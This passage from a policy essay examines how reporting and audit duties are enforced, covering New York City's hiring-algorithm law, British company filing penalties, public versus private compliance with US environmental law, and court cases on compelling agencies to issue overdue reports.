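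The city's telephone hotline, 311, was partly to blame. State auditors made 12 test calls about hiring tools, and 75 percent never reached the department, according to a DLA Piper blog post. Twelve calls are too few to measure the failure rate precisely, but enough to show that something was wrong. Operators often sent callers to other agencies, and told one to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

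Problems with the hotline can't be the main reason for so few complaints, though. If it lost three of every four real complaints, the two that arrived would imply that people had made only about eight. A likelier reason is that candidates are supposed to learn about the software from the employer's notice, so an employer that illegally sends no notice also hides the violation from the people who might report it.

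In June 2025, just before the audit period ended, the department's commissioner told the City Council that the department had not received a significant number of complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She said it had no expertise in artificial intelligence or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law from the previous mayor, and would continue with an "education-first" approach. She cited public hearings, roundtables and notices to community groups, whereas the state auditors found little outreach. Both accounts may be accurate, since much of the work she described took place while the department was writing the rules or soon afterwards.

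A lack of resources plausibly explains some of this. Investigating thousands of employers would be expensive, and the Council had given a consumer protection agency a technical job. But the department didn't use the help it already had. It had written an "Enforcement Workbook" for these investigations and didn't follow it, according to DLA Piper. It also had an arrangement with the city's Office of Technology and Innovation for technical advice, but didn't consult the office when deciding whether companies might be violating the law. Using either would have taken some staff time, but not a new budget.

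It is less clear how far the department could have gone without a complaint. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, but state auditors thought that the law allowed proactive enforcement and that the department rarely tried it. The auditors are surely right about the simplest kind, because an official needs no special power to read an employer's website or search discrimination cases for the names of companies that use hiring software. The department's power to demand private records is less certain. The commissioner can issue subpoenas, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), but the law firm makes this point while discussing the city's general consumer protection law.

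### What the department agreed to and what it has done since

The department told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, but this is a weak defence because it had barely looked for any. According to Timko and Schmidt, it fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, staff training and more use of the city's technical experts. It also agreed to check whether employers renew their audits each year. That would be useful, because Gerchick and colleagues found follow-up reports in 2024 for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although some employers may have stopped using the tools.

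The department declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody reports. It also did not commit to investigating all the potential violations the auditors had found, though it said it might look at some of them. The blog post mentioned above says the department accepted "more proactive reviews", but Timko and Schmidt's fuller account suggests that these would mostly concern employers it already knows about. If so, an employer that has never posted an audit is little more likely to be caught than before.

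The department has since become much more active overall. Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration took office in January 2026, and the new commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The mayor has announced plans to add 71 positions to a staff of 450. In September the department announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, with an initial budget of $4 million, to help build cases. Mayuga had said the department lacked this kind of expertise.

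Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) reports that on 1 October the department and two other city agencies warned in a joint statement that a company cannot escape responsibility for breaking the law by blaming an algorithm. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated employment decision tools and other algorithms affect employees.

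No fine under Local Law 144 had been publicly reported by late November 2026. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in 2025. There may have been a few, because Timko and Schmidt report that state auditors called such actions "rare" rather than absent. WilmerHale's survey of the department's work, dated 26 November 2026, lists Local Law 144 among the laws the department enforces but mentions no case or penalty under it. A law firm warning its clients about the department would have good reason to mention a large fine, so the omission is some evidence that there hadn't been one. The department could still have settled smaller cases without publicity.

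The department has won large penalties in other kinds of cases. In September 2026 the delivery company DoorDash agreed to pay $131.5 million to settle claims that it had underpaid workers or paid them late. The settlement also lets workers send details of their trips to the department, so that its analysts can look for further violations. Delivery workers can compare their pay with the hours they worked, but a rejected job candidate has no similar evidence to send and may not know that software was involved.

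### The city's own algorithms

Local Law 35 of 2022 also requires New York's own agencies to report every year on the "algorithmic tools" they use. The Office of Technology and Innovation publishes the answers in one dataset, *Algorithmic Tools Compliance Report*, which makes them far easier to find than employers' bias audits. The dataset describes what each tool is for, what data it uses and how far outside vendors are involved.

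The duty covers a tool only if it uses machine learning or a similar method, makes decisions or helps to make them, and meets certain other conditions (NYC Office of Technology and Innovation, 2026). An agency therefore has to judge whether its software meets the definition, much as an employer does under Local Law 144. Unlike with employers, the city knows which agencies it has and can at least ask each of them for an answer.

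The office hasn't always asked every agency to report. It worked with 45 agencies on the 2023 reports and then approached 24 more offices, including the City Council, according to an official's testimony in citymeetings.nyc's *Local Law 35 reporting on algorithmic tools* (2024). That makes 69, compared with the 144 bodies that the equal employment commission must audit. Many of those 144 are community boards, though, which probably have little software to report.

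In 2026 the State Comptroller followed up on a 2023 audit of how city agencies govern AI. As of April, the city had only partly implemented his recommendations, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). The city had defined AI, published preliminary guidance on generative AI and begun assessing the risks of some tools. But it still had no complete inventory of AI tools because, like the federal government, it relied on agencies to report their own. Some of its risk assessments were voluntary, and the public had no formal way to raise concerns about a system.

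The technology office replied that its latest Local Law 35 report, published in March, documented a record number of tools. That is progress, but to find out how many tools are still missing, someone would have to compare the agencies' answers with independent evidence, such as their contracts or the software on their computers.

A new city office could do some of this work. Laws the Council passed in 2025 require the city to set up an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to analyse agencies' tools, evaluate their risks and create a process for public complaints. The office was due by June 2026. In July City Hall told City & State that it was moving ahead with the office and had budgeted for six positions, but by late August it had announced nothing more about the office's work.

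## How companies perform under similar duties

Some New York employers paid for bias audits of their hiring software and then never posted them, so private companies can neglect a legal duty much as public bodies do. Cases like this don't show whether companies usually do better, because companies and public bodies seldom have the same duties. British companies offer one useful comparison because they must produce several kinds of report with very different penalties for failing to do so, which can show how similar companies respond to each. The United States offers another because governments and private owners both run power plants, hospitals and water systems under the same environmental rules, which can show whether the type of owner makes a difference.

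### Annual accounts

Every British limited company, even one that is tiny or doesn't trade, must send yearly accounts to Companies House, the government agency that keeps the register of companies. According to Companies House's *Late filing penalties*, a private company has nine months from the end of its financial year to file, and a public company has six. The agency always knows which companies owe accounts, because a company doesn't legally exist until it is on the register.

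A private company that files up to a month late owes £150. The penalty rises in steps to £1,500 after six months, and public companies pay four or five times as much. The penalty doubles if the company was also late the year before. It is automatic, and the registrar cannot cancel it but can decline to collect it in exceptional circumstances. A fire that destroys a company's records days before the deadline might qualify, but an accountant's illness probably won't. A company that disagrees can appeal through four levels, according to a report by Companies House's independent adjudicators (Companies House, 2026).

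In the year to March 2026, companies incurred 303,412 of these penalties, worth £156.6 million, according to Companies House's *Annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026). Doubled penalties for repeat offenders accounted for 73,374 of them and half the total value.

The usual compliance figure is the share of annual accounts that companies have filed, which was 98.5 percent on 31 March 2025 (Companies House 2025). This is a snapshot of one day and doesn't measure punctuality, so a company whose accounts were due in September and arrived in December counts as compliant by March. Companies House's *Annual Report and Accounts 2020/21* labels what appears to be the same measure "filed up to date".

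The number of penalties is a better measure of how many companies file on time. There were 303,412 penalties on a register of 5.48 million companies, or about 5.5 for every 100. The late share must be a little higher among companies that owed accounts, since about 815,000 companies were less than a year old and most of those didn't owe any yet. Leaving them out gives about 6.5 percent, so very roughly 94 percent of companies file on time. Both measures probably overstate compliance, because a company that never files may eventually be struck off the register and stop counting as overdue.

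This is still much better than the record of the large American agencies that owed reports on their websites, or of English councils. The comparison with councils is unfair, though, because most small companies don't need an audit.

Companies House published its own accounts for the year to March 2025 on 4 November. It wasn't late, because company deadlines don't apply to it, but a public company with the same year-end would have been five weeks late and owed a £1,500 penalty.

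### How much the automatic penalty matters

Companies must also file a yearly confirmation statement, which confirms that the register's details about them are correct. It usually takes much less work than preparing accounts, but the automatic penalty doesn't apply to it. Failing to file either document is a crime. Since March 2024 Companies House has also been able to fine a company over a missing confirmation statement, but only if an official is satisfied beyond reasonable doubt that the company committed an offence.

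More companies are late with the confirmation statement than with their accounts, although the statement is easier to prepare. Company Watch's *Trend* (2024), a table from a firm that sells data on companies, shows this for each of the ten years to 2023–24, counting the annual return that preceded the statement. In March 2025, 2.9 percent of companies were overdue with the statement and 1.5 percent with their accounts. The comparison is fairly close, since the same companies file both documents with the same agency, for the same register. The automatic penalty for late accounts is probably part of the reason for the difference, but banks and tax officials also want to see accounts, which gives companies another reason to prepare them.

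The pandemic provides a second piece of evidence. When Companies House suspended debt collection in 2020–21, the share of companies with overdue accounts rose from 1.3 to 2.2 percent, while the share with overdue confirmation statements fell from 2.8 to 2.5 percent. Disruption to businesses alone should have raised both shares, though closed offices and sick staff may have delayed accounts more because they take more work. Penalties also continued to build up during the suspension, so a company that expected to pay eventually had little reason to file late.

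Even without an automatic fine, about 97 percent of companies are up to date with their confirmation statements. Other features that both duties share, such as a complete list of who must file what, presumably explain much of this compliance. Companies House also sent more than 39 million emails and reminders about companies' obligations in 2025–26.

The size of a fine matters little if nobody imposes it. The table also includes a register of overseas entities that own land in Britain, which Parliament created in 2022 to combat money laundering.

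| Duty | Penalty | Must an official decide to act? | Times used in 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual accounts | £150 to £7,500, doubled for repeat lateness | No | 303,412 |
| Confirmation statement | £250 to £2,000 | Yes | 703 |
| Register of overseas entities | £10,000 to £50,000 per property for failing to register | Yes | 1, with 19 earlier penalties reversed |
| Modern slavery statement | No fine, only a court order | Yes | No reported use |

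The groups differ greatly in size, with only 33,100 overseas entities on their register. But at the 2025 rate, more than 150,000 companies are overdue with confirmation statements at any one time, and Companies House fined 703. For most of the year it was still piloting these fines, aimed at companies that repeatedly failed to file. Overseas owners are harder to pursue because serving legal notices abroad is slow and their addresses are often wrong. The agency paused penalties against them for part of 2024–25 and has since reissued some.

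Companies House imposes the accounts penalty automatically but fails to collect much of the money. In 2025–26 it collected £93.2 million and wrote off £106.9 million, much of the latter probably from earlier years. Nearly three-quarters of the amount written off had gone through the full debt collection process, and another 19 percent was owed by companies that no longer existed. The agency also received 56,888 appeals. Its parent department paid £14.5 million for this work, so even an automatic penalty requires a budget for enforcement staff.

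### Modern slavery statements and pay gaps

Since 2015, companies that do business in Britain and have a turnover above £36 million have had to publish a yearly statement on slavery in their operations and supply chains, as Geldards' *Modern Slavery Reform* explains. According to Osborne Clarke's *Why are fewer businesses setting goals to combat modern slavery?*, a company can comply by stating that it has taken no steps.

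If a company publishes nothing, a minister can ask the High Court for an injunction ordering it to publish. No minister has done so, according to Travers Smith's *Modern Slavery Act*. Linklaters' *UK government responds to House of Lords Select Committee report* records the government's explanation that going to court is expensive and compliance is difficult to assess.

Because compliance is hard to assess, it is also hard to calculate a rate comparable with the one for accounts. The Act doesn't set up a register of companies that owe a statement, so an official would first have to work out which companies exceed the turnover threshold and then search for each one's statement. Researchers had the same problem with New York employers.

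The evidence on what the statements contain is better. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Amendments to the Modern Slavery Act 2015*, a House of Lords committee found in 2024 that the statements varied so much that it was difficult to hold companies to account, and concluded that nobody had meaningfully enforced the duty. Government data for 2024–25, cited by Osborne Clarke, show that just over half of the businesses concerned had set goals, which the law doesn't require.

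A company with a turnover above £36 million has accountants and usually lawyers, so a lack of staff is unlikely to explain a poor or missing statement. A likelier reason is that the company will face no penalty. Failing to file accounts does carry a penalty, but accounts also have a standard form and there is a complete list of the companies that must file them, so comparing the two duties can't separate the effects of these three differences.

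On 30 June 2026 the government introduced the Immigration and Asylum Bill, which would tighten the slavery duty (Skadden, *Proposed Amendments to the UK Modern Slavery Act*, 2026). A company would have to address a set list of topics. For each topic, it could disclose what it does, state that there is no risk, or admit a risk and explain why it has done nothing (Jenner & Block, *What Global Companies Need to Know*). A company that failed to comply without a reasonable excuse could be fined. An official would still have to find the company and reject its excuse, so this fine would work more like the one for confirmation statements than the one for accounts.

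The slavery duty applies to companies but not to public bodies. According to Linklaters, the Lords committee wanted to extend it to public bodies, and the government said only that it was reviewing the question.

Gender pay gap reporting is easier to enforce than slavery statements but harder to enforce than accounts. Since 2017, British employers with at least 250 staff have had to publish the difference between men's and women's average pay each year. The rules set a deadline and prescribe the calculations, and the results are collected on a government website, which makes a missing or implausible report easier to notice. But there is no automatic fine, so the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which oversees the duty, has to decide to pursue an employer.

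Public employers must report these figures too. Companies House reported in March 2026 that its mean gap was 7.9 percent in favour of men, down from 12.9 percent in 2024. Anyone can compare such a figure with last year's or another employer's. It is much harder to compare two companies' descriptions of what they have done about slavery.

### Accounts that arrive on time and may be false

A company can file every document on time and still be a front for fraud. For most of the register's history, Companies House largely accepted what companies sent it. In March 2024, the registrar gained new powers to query suspicious filings, demand further evidence and reject filings that didn't satisfy her.

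In 2025–26 Companies House removed 22,900 documents with inaccurate or misleading information, and removed personal details used without consent from 77,900 company formation documents. It also stopped 26,797 suspicious filings from reaching the register, up from 10,588 the year before, though better detection may explain the increase. In one case, three connected companies had registered more than 11,000 others without proper checks, and many of those had no real presence in Britain. The compliance rate counts sham companies as compliant if they file their accounts by the deadline.

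On 18 November 2025 Companies House began requiring directors, and the people who control companies, to prove their identity. Those already in place had a year to comply. The agency expected to verify between six and seven million people by November 2026 and had recorded about 3.8 million verifications by the end of March 2026. The identity check doesn't test whether a company's accounts are accurate. From April 2028 small companies will also have to file a profit and loss account, although they can keep it off the public register, according to ICAEW's *Filing requirements and defective accounts*. That will give officials more figures to compare with other records.

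So the high filing rate shows only that most companies file on time. Automatic penalties work well for enforcing deadlines because a computer can check whether a filing is late. But a person has to decide whether a balance sheet is false, and usually needs some power to demand evidence.

### Public and private owners under the same rules

British accounts and American agency reports differ in too many ways to show whether public bodies comply less because they are public. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) makes a closer comparison, between publicly and privately owned facilities that do the same job under the same American law.

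The air pollution data are federal records from 2000 to 2011 on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals, which the Clean Air Act regulates because they emit pollutants. Governments owned 11 percent of the plants and 18 percent of the hospitals. The data for the Safe Drinking Water Act are records from 2010 to 2013 on 4,277 water utilities that each served at least 10,000 people, and 89 percent of these utilities were public. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the standards under both laws, and states do much of the daily enforcement.

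They measured two kinds of violation under each law. An air polluter could be in general noncompliance, which includes paperwork failures, or be a "high-priority violator", which usually means it breaks pollution limits, often persistently. A water utility could commit a health violation, such as exceeding the limit for a contaminant, or a monitoring violation, such as testing too rarely or reporting a problem late.

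A simplified version of their model is

V = a + bG + controls

where V is a facility's violations in a given year and G is 1 if a government owns it and 0 if a private owner does. If b is positive, public facilities violate more than private ones that match them on everything the controls measure. (The actual models were logistic and negative binomial regressions, which suit yes-or-no outcomes and counts.)

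The controls included past violations and enforcement, and the surrounding county's income, poverty, unemployment and racial makeup. For air polluters, they also included inspections and whether the facility was a major source of pollution. For water utilities, they included size, whether the system was new, and whether the utility bought its water or drew it from the ground. The models also allowed for differences between states and between years.

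| Violation | Difference if the owner is public | Compared with the average |
|---|---|---|
| Air: general noncompliance | 1 percentage point more likely | 9% higher |
| Air: high-priority violator | 1 percentage point more likely | 20% higher |
| Water: health | 0.02 more a year | 14% higher |
| Water: monitoring | 0.18 more a year | 29% higher |

All four differences are statistically significant, but none is huge. In a typical year, about 110 of every 1,000 air polluters in the study were in general noncompliance, and public ownership would raise that number by roughly ten.

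Monitoring violations are the most relevant to neglected reports, because they are failures to collect information or pass it on. They are also mostly within managers' control, whereas a health violation may result from a dirty river. Konisky and Teodoro found the largest proportional difference in monitoring violations.

The results for penalties are weaker. Among air polluters that broke the rules, publicly owned ones were about 20 percent less likely than private ones to be fined, but only about 1 percent less likely to receive any sanction, a difference that could easily be chance. Public water utilities were 3 percentage points less likely to face formal action, which also wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.18). The researchers still count this difference as evidence because their data cover nearly every case. The data do show that the difference existed in those years, but not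 that public ownership caused it, because random variation can produce a gap of this size even in complete records.

### Why a public body might resist

Political scientists had expected a result like this for decades. In their 1977 essay "Can the Government Regulate Itself?", James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal argued, in Konisky and Teodoro's summary, that a public agency has vaguer goals than a company and is harder to punish. It also has allies in the legislature, the courts and interest groups, so it can often obtain an exemption easily when a regulator challenges it. Wilson and Rachal concluded that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible".

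They and later writers usually cite the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company. It wanted to build the Tellico Dam despite laws protecting the environment and endangered species. It lost a series of disputes with other agencies and in court, but Congress then exempted the dam. A private developer could also lobby for an exemption, but would usually have a weaker claim on legislators.

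*Regulation Inside Government* (1999), by Christopher Hood and colleagues, studies the auditors, inspectors and other bodies that oversee Britain's public sector. It uses the idea of relational distance, meaning how little an overseer and those being overseen have in common socially and professionally. For example, an inspector who used to run a prison may talk to a prison governor about failings, while a stranger would send a formal notice. Oversight by an insider isn't necessarily worse, because a former governor also knows where to look for problems.

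Konisky and Teodoro built on such ideas by assuming that an organization obeys a rule when obeying burdens it less than breaking it. Suppose a water utility needs a new filter that costs $5 million. A private company can raise its prices, or ask the commission that sets them for permission. Getting the money is harder for a city utility, because its manager has to persuade elected officials to raise water bills, which they may refuse to do before an election.

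A city also has less to lose than a company from breaking the rule. A fine on a company takes money from its owners, who may then replace the manager, whereas a fine on a city utility moves public money from one part of government to another, and the residents who drink the water pay it. A regulator can threaten to close a company, but as Konisky and Teodoro point out, the EPA could hardly put the Navy out of business. Bad publicity can quickly drive away a company's customers and investors, which is less of a worry for a public monopoly.

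Officials have less reason to penalise a city that is likely to get the penalty overturned through its political allies, since their work may be wasted. They may also depend on the city's cooperation in other matters, or sympathise with its managers as fellow public servants. Regulators therefore focus on companies, and public bodies learn that violations carry less risk for them than for companies.

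### Objections

The study finds that public facilities commit more violations and, less clearly, receive fewer penalties, but it doesn't show that this reasoning is the cause, because it doesn't measure political costs, appeals or regulators' sympathies. Other mechanisms could produce the same pattern. For instance, public hospitals may act as providers of last resort and have less money to spend on their boilers. Konisky and Teodoro acknowledge this difficulty and argue that a lack of money is itself partly political. They also call for case studies of how regulators decide.

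The controls are also limited. For air polluters, they omit a power plant's age and fuel, so some of the difference may come from the equipment if governments own more of the old or coal-fired plants. The income and poverty figures describe whole counties rather than the people a facility serves. The theory also concerns for-profit companies, but many private American hospitals are charities.

When the researchers included every kind of large air polluter in the federal records, the difference was still positive but no longer statistically significant. They attribute this to the mix of facilities, since a municipal incinerator and a corporate smelter have little in common. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the air result depends on two industries. The water result is more robust, since it holds for federal, state, local and tribal owners and under several alternative models.

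An earlier study of American water systems by Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec (2008) concluded that ownership made little difference to compliance. Konisky and Teodoro reply that the study's own analysis shows several differences in compliance by ownership, and that its results broadly agree with theirs after allowing for the different methods. Since researchers can describe similar results so differently, it is reasonable to doubt how large the effect is.

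Poor detection is less of a problem. GAO found in 2011 that states underreported water violations to the EPA. If states are gentler with public utilities, they probably leave out more of those utilities' violations, so the true difference would be larger than the one the study found.

In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky warned against taking the findings as support for selling public utilities to private owners, because privatisation can reduce accountability and lead to overspending on infrastructure. He suggested that giving public agencies stronger incentives and more help might also work.

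### From power plants to overseers

Konisky and Teodoro's findings apply only by analogy to an agency that skips a report to Congress. A city power plant that breaks its permit has an overseer that inspects it and keeps records, whereas the agency is usually an overseer itself, and most of the time nobody is checking on it.

Negligent overseers resemble city utilities in some ways. A fine on either moves public money around, and whoever imposed one on an overseer would face the same political consequences. British-style automatic penalties are therefore easier to use against companies, including AI developers, than against the public bodies that supervise them. New York's equal employment commission had to audit the Mayor's office while asking the Mayor for money, so there was very little relational distance between them.

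The argument about the cost of obeying applies less well to reporting duties. A new filter may require higher water bills, but a report mostly requires staff time, and few voters would notice the expense. When an overseer neglects a cheap report, it probably isn't because elected officials refused to pay for it.

Public ownership raised violations by 9 to 29 percent, but most public plants and utilities still obeyed most of the rules. That difference is far too small to explain why most of the federal agencies that owed an AI regulatory plan hadn't written one. Public utilities that must report regularly to a regulator comply fairly well, whereas large private companies can apparently ignore the slavery duty without consequences.

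This suggests that the design of a duty matters more than who owes it, though no study in either country compares the two. A direct test would need public bodies and companies that owe the same report to the same overseer on the same date. British pay gap reporting nearly meets these conditions, since it covers large employers in both sectors, but their deadlines differ by a few days.

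## Who can compel an overseer to act

A British company that files its accounts late incurs a penalty automatically. Legislatures rarely set automatic penalties for public overseers, so when an overseer neglects a duty, someone has to make it act, and the law often limits who can try.

Suppose a law requires a workplace safety agency to publish a report on warehouse accidents by 31 March every year and send a copy to the legislature. By September, the agency has not published the report. A union of warehouse workers wants the figures for safety negotiations with employers. Its chances of getting them depend on where it is and how the legislature worded the duty.

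### Federal courts in the United States

The Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies work, lets courts "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". Judges have read the Act narrowly, although its wording seems to cover a missing report.

Courts are most reluctant to interfere with decisions about enforcement. Prisoners facing execution by lethal injection in Oklahoma and Texas asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to act against the states' use of drugs it hadn't approved for executions, and the FDA refused. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review such a refusal. It reasoned that an agency can't pursue every violation and knows better than a judge which ones deserve its limited staff. The Court also reasoned that an agency that does nothing isn't using force against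 anyone's liberty or property, and that its choice resembles a prosecutor's decision not to charge someone.

Congress can overcome the presumption by specifying when an agency must act. The Court's example was a law under which the Secretary of Labor "shall" investigate a union member's complaint about a union election and "shall" sue if he finds probable cause. The Court also left open whether judges could review a policy of non-enforcement so extreme that the agency had abdicated its responsibilities. Justice Marshall agreed that the prisoners should lose but thought courts should review refusals to enforce and defer to agencies that gave sensible reasons.

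Because of this presumption, the union would probably lose if it asked a court to make the agency inspect a particular warehouse. So would a job applicant who asked a court to make a federal agency investigate hiring software more actively than New York's consumer department did. But publishing a report isn't enforcement against anyone, so the presumption shouldn't stop the union from suing over the report.

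The union would also have to show that the agency failed to take a specific step. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance*, a 2004 U.S. Supreme Court case, an environmental group complained that the Bureau of Land Management had let off-road vehicles damage land that Congress might later protect as wilderness. The law required the bureau to keep the land fit for protection but let it decide how. The Court ruled unanimously that judges can compel only a discrete act that the law requires. A duty to "supervise warehouses effectively" would fail this test, but a yearly report easily meets it because it is a single document with a due date.

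Even then, a court may give the agency more time. The usual test for unreasonable delay comes from *TRAC v. FCC*, which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., decided in 1984. Judges apply a "rule of reason" and consider:

- whether Congress set a timetable
- whether the delay threatens health and welfare or only money
- what other work the agency would have to put off
- whom the delay harms, and how badly

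An agency can lose even if it did not act in bad faith. The Federal Communications Commission in that case had gone almost five years without resolving claims that AT&T had overcharged its customers. The commission had promised to decide soon, so the judges demanded progress reports instead of ordering a decision.

Courts disagree about how much of this test applies when a statute sets an exact deadline. The Washington court still weighs the agency's other work. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has held that a judge must order the agency to act once it misses a deadline set by Congress. The union would therefore rather sue in San Francisco than in Washington.

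### Standing, and reports owed to Congress

The union's hardest task would probably be to prove standing, the right to bring the case. A plaintiff in federal court must have suffered a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court order would probably remedy. Annoyance that an agency is breaking the law doesn't count as a concrete injury.

Courts may also refuse to review whether a report to Congress is adequate. In the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Hodel* (1988), California argued that the Interior Secretary had told Congress too little about why he rejected the state's proposals on offshore oil leasing. The judges refused to decide whether the explanation was detailed enough. They thought Congress could judge this for itself, and worried about "flooding an already over-burdened judicial system with failure-to-report cases".

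A decade later, the Ninth Circuit followed the same reasoning in *Guerrero v. Clinton* (1998). An agreement with Micronesia and the Marshall Islands let their citizens live and work in the United States. The President had to report to Congress every year on how this affected Hawaii and the American territories. Congress received a report in 1989 and then nothing until September 1996, ten months after Guam, Hawaii and the Northern Mariana Islands sued.

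By then the only remaining dispute was whether the 1996 report was adequate, and the judges held that no court could review that. Congress had ordered the report for its own use and didn't have to act on it, so a better report might not have brought the islands any money. The judges also refused to issue a writ of mandamus, a court order directing an official to perform a duty. Mandamus is available only for ministerial duties, which are so specific that the official has no choice about whether or how to perform them, and writing an "adequate" report involves a great deal of choice.

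*Guerrero* didn't settle what happens if an agency sends no report at all, because the 1996 report had ended that part of the dispute. The case is nonetheless often read as closing the courts to anyone who wants a missing report. Although the islands lost, Congress received further reports in January 1997 and January 1998, so the lawsuit may have prompted officials to start reporting again.

Later judges have still read the decision broadly. In the Ninth Circuit's *American Small Business League v. Maria Contreras-Sweet* (2018), a business group claimed that the Small Business Administration had relied on miscalculations when it reported that agencies were meeting their goals. The court dismissed the case because the report was "purely informational". That ruling isn't binding precedent, but it shows how little a plaintiff can do about an inaccurate report that was submitted on time.

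Courts can review a report that has legal consequences. The judges in *Guerrero* contrasted the islands' case with a whaling law that imposed sanctions automatically if the Commerce Secretary certified that a country was undermining conservation. Courts could review his decision about certifying because the sanctions depended on it. A legislature that wants judges to enforce a reporting duty could therefore attach a legal consequence to the report.

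A court could also order an agency to involve the public. The Global Change Research Act of 1990 requires the government to revise its climate research plan every three years and to assess the science every four. By the summer of 2007, the plan was a year late and the assessment more than two and a half years late. Three environmental groups sued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California and won in *Center for Biological Diversity v. Brennan* (2007).

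The government relied on *Guerrero*, but Judge Saundra Armstrong pointed out that the Act also required officials to publish a summary of the plan and invite comments. By producing no plan, they had denied the groups information and a chance to take part. The claim about the assessment was harder, since the Act required officials to send it only to the President and Congress. She accepted that claim on the narrower ground that public comments on the plan would indirectly shape the assessment. The government had promised in its guidelines to consult the public on the assessment too, but she held that she couldn't enforce the guidelines because they weren't law.

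The judge gave the administration until 31 May 2008 to produce the assessment (JURIST, 2007), and officials published it a few days before the deadline. The groups had sued in November 2006, according to The New York Sun's *Administration Ordered To Release Overdue Global-Warming Plan*, so they waited about eighteen months for it.

This is encouraging for the union, because its law also orders publication. But other courts don't have to follow a single district judge, and the Supreme Court has since made standing harder to prove. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, a 2021 case about credit reports, the Court said that a lack of information is an injury only if it harms the plaintiff in some way. The union would need a member who could explain what harm the accident figures would have let him avoid. If the law had told the agency to report only to Congress, people outside Congress would have almost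 no way to enforce the duty in federal court. Individual legislators may not do much better. Senator John Kerry and Congressman Jay Inslee asked to join the climate case, and Armstrong turned them down.

### Suits over missed deadlines

Congress can make suing easier, as it did in the Clean Air Act, which allows "any person" to sue the EPA for failing to perform a duty that is not discretionary. The plaintiff must give the EPA 60 days' notice and still needs standing, which is usually easy to show for an environmental group whose members breathe the polluted air. The court can also order the EPA to pay the group's legal costs.

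If the Act says that the EPA "shall" revise a standard by a certain date and the EPA misses it, the two sides have little to argue about except a new deadline. They usually agree on one and ask the judge to approve it, which lets the court enforce it.

Despite these suits, the EPA misses most of its deadlines. Wu (2025), in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation*, cites a 2005 GAO count in which the EPA was late with 256 of 338 actions (76 percent) that the Clean Air Act required. Other agencies also run late. Gersen and O'Connell (2008), in *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, found that about 8 percent of federal rulemakings had a statutory deadline, and that agencies finished these an average of 386 days late, or 508 days for significant rules. Mastrodimos (2023) reports that federal agencies have missed more than 1,400 statutory deadlines.

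Agencies might have taken even longer without deadlines, so these figures don't show that deadlines are useless. Some deadlines were also never realistic. Wu reports that the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, required agencies to write more than 400 rules within a year, and that they had written 224 by May 2023. Both this count and Gersen and O'Connell's averages cover rules, which need economic analysis and public consultation, so an agency that misses a deadline for a report has less of an excuse.

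Congress sometimes backs a deadline with a "hammer", a default that takes effect if the agency is late. Under a 1990 law on food labels, the FDA's proposed rules would become final if the agency missed its deadline for finishing them. A hammer works only if Congress can write an acceptable default in advance, and it can't write one for accident figures that nobody has collected.

Wu instead proposes rewarding an agency that meets its deadline with lighter judicial review of the rule it produces, which would save it time and legal costs. This might help an understaffed agency, but people harmed by a careless rule would have less chance of overturning it. The reward would also give agencies little reason to deliver most reports on time, since courts hardly review their contents anyway.

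### The case for judicial restraint

Judges have good reason to hesitate before ordering an agency to perform a legal duty. An agency without enough money for all its duties has to neglect some, and if courts enforce whichever duties people sue over, plaintiffs end up deciding which are neglected. The plaintiffs are likely to be organisations with lawyers, and their priorities may differ from everyone else's.

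In 1991, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to order the FDA to speed up its decisions on Barr Laboratories' applications to sell generic drugs. The law gave the FDA 180 days to decide on such applications, and it was taking far longer. The judges agreed that the FDA was breaking the law, but they refused because the order would have moved Barr to the front of the queue and every other company back a place.

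Some critics say that deadline settlements also let a friendly agency and a campaign group agree on policy in private. In 2014, GAO found that 9 of the 32 major rules the EPA had issued over about five years followed settlements of deadline suits, and that the settlements set dates but not the content of the rules. GAO concluded that the settlements had a limited effect on the EPA's priorities. Still, dates matter when staff are scarce, because agencies finish work that has a court deadline before other work.

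The argument for restraint is strongest when a plaintiff wants inspections or prosecutions, because these take a lot of staff and an agency has to choose among them. It is weaker for a single report on accidents that the agency may already record. But if anyone could sue over any of the thousands of reporting duties, a judge might have to order the customs service to write its report on dog and cat fur. Congress could avoid this by repealing useless duties, though it has been slow to do so.

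Judicial restraint also has a drawback. Congress doesn't keep a full list of the reports it has ordered, so it often can't tell that one is missing. The judges in *Hodel* gave this problem little attention and assumed that Congress would notice an inadequate report and act on it.

### California's writ of mandate

The union would have a better chance against a state agency in California. A state court there can issue a writ of mandate, which orders a public body to perform a legal duty. The petitioner must show that the duty is clear and present, and usually ministerial, and must have no other adequate remedy.

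Normally the petitioner also needs a personal stake in the outcome. But since the 1940s, California's courts have made an exception for people who want to enforce a public duty. They need only be citizens interested in having the law carried out, so the union wouldn't need to find a member harmed by the missing figures.

Publishing a report by 31 March is a clearly ministerial duty, so the union would have a good argument. The court could order the agency to publish the report by a new date, though it probably wouldn't supervise the report's findings on accidents beyond checking that the required topics were covered. If the agency disobeyed, the judge could hold its officials in contempt. A petitioner who wins a significant benefit for the public can also recover legal fees.

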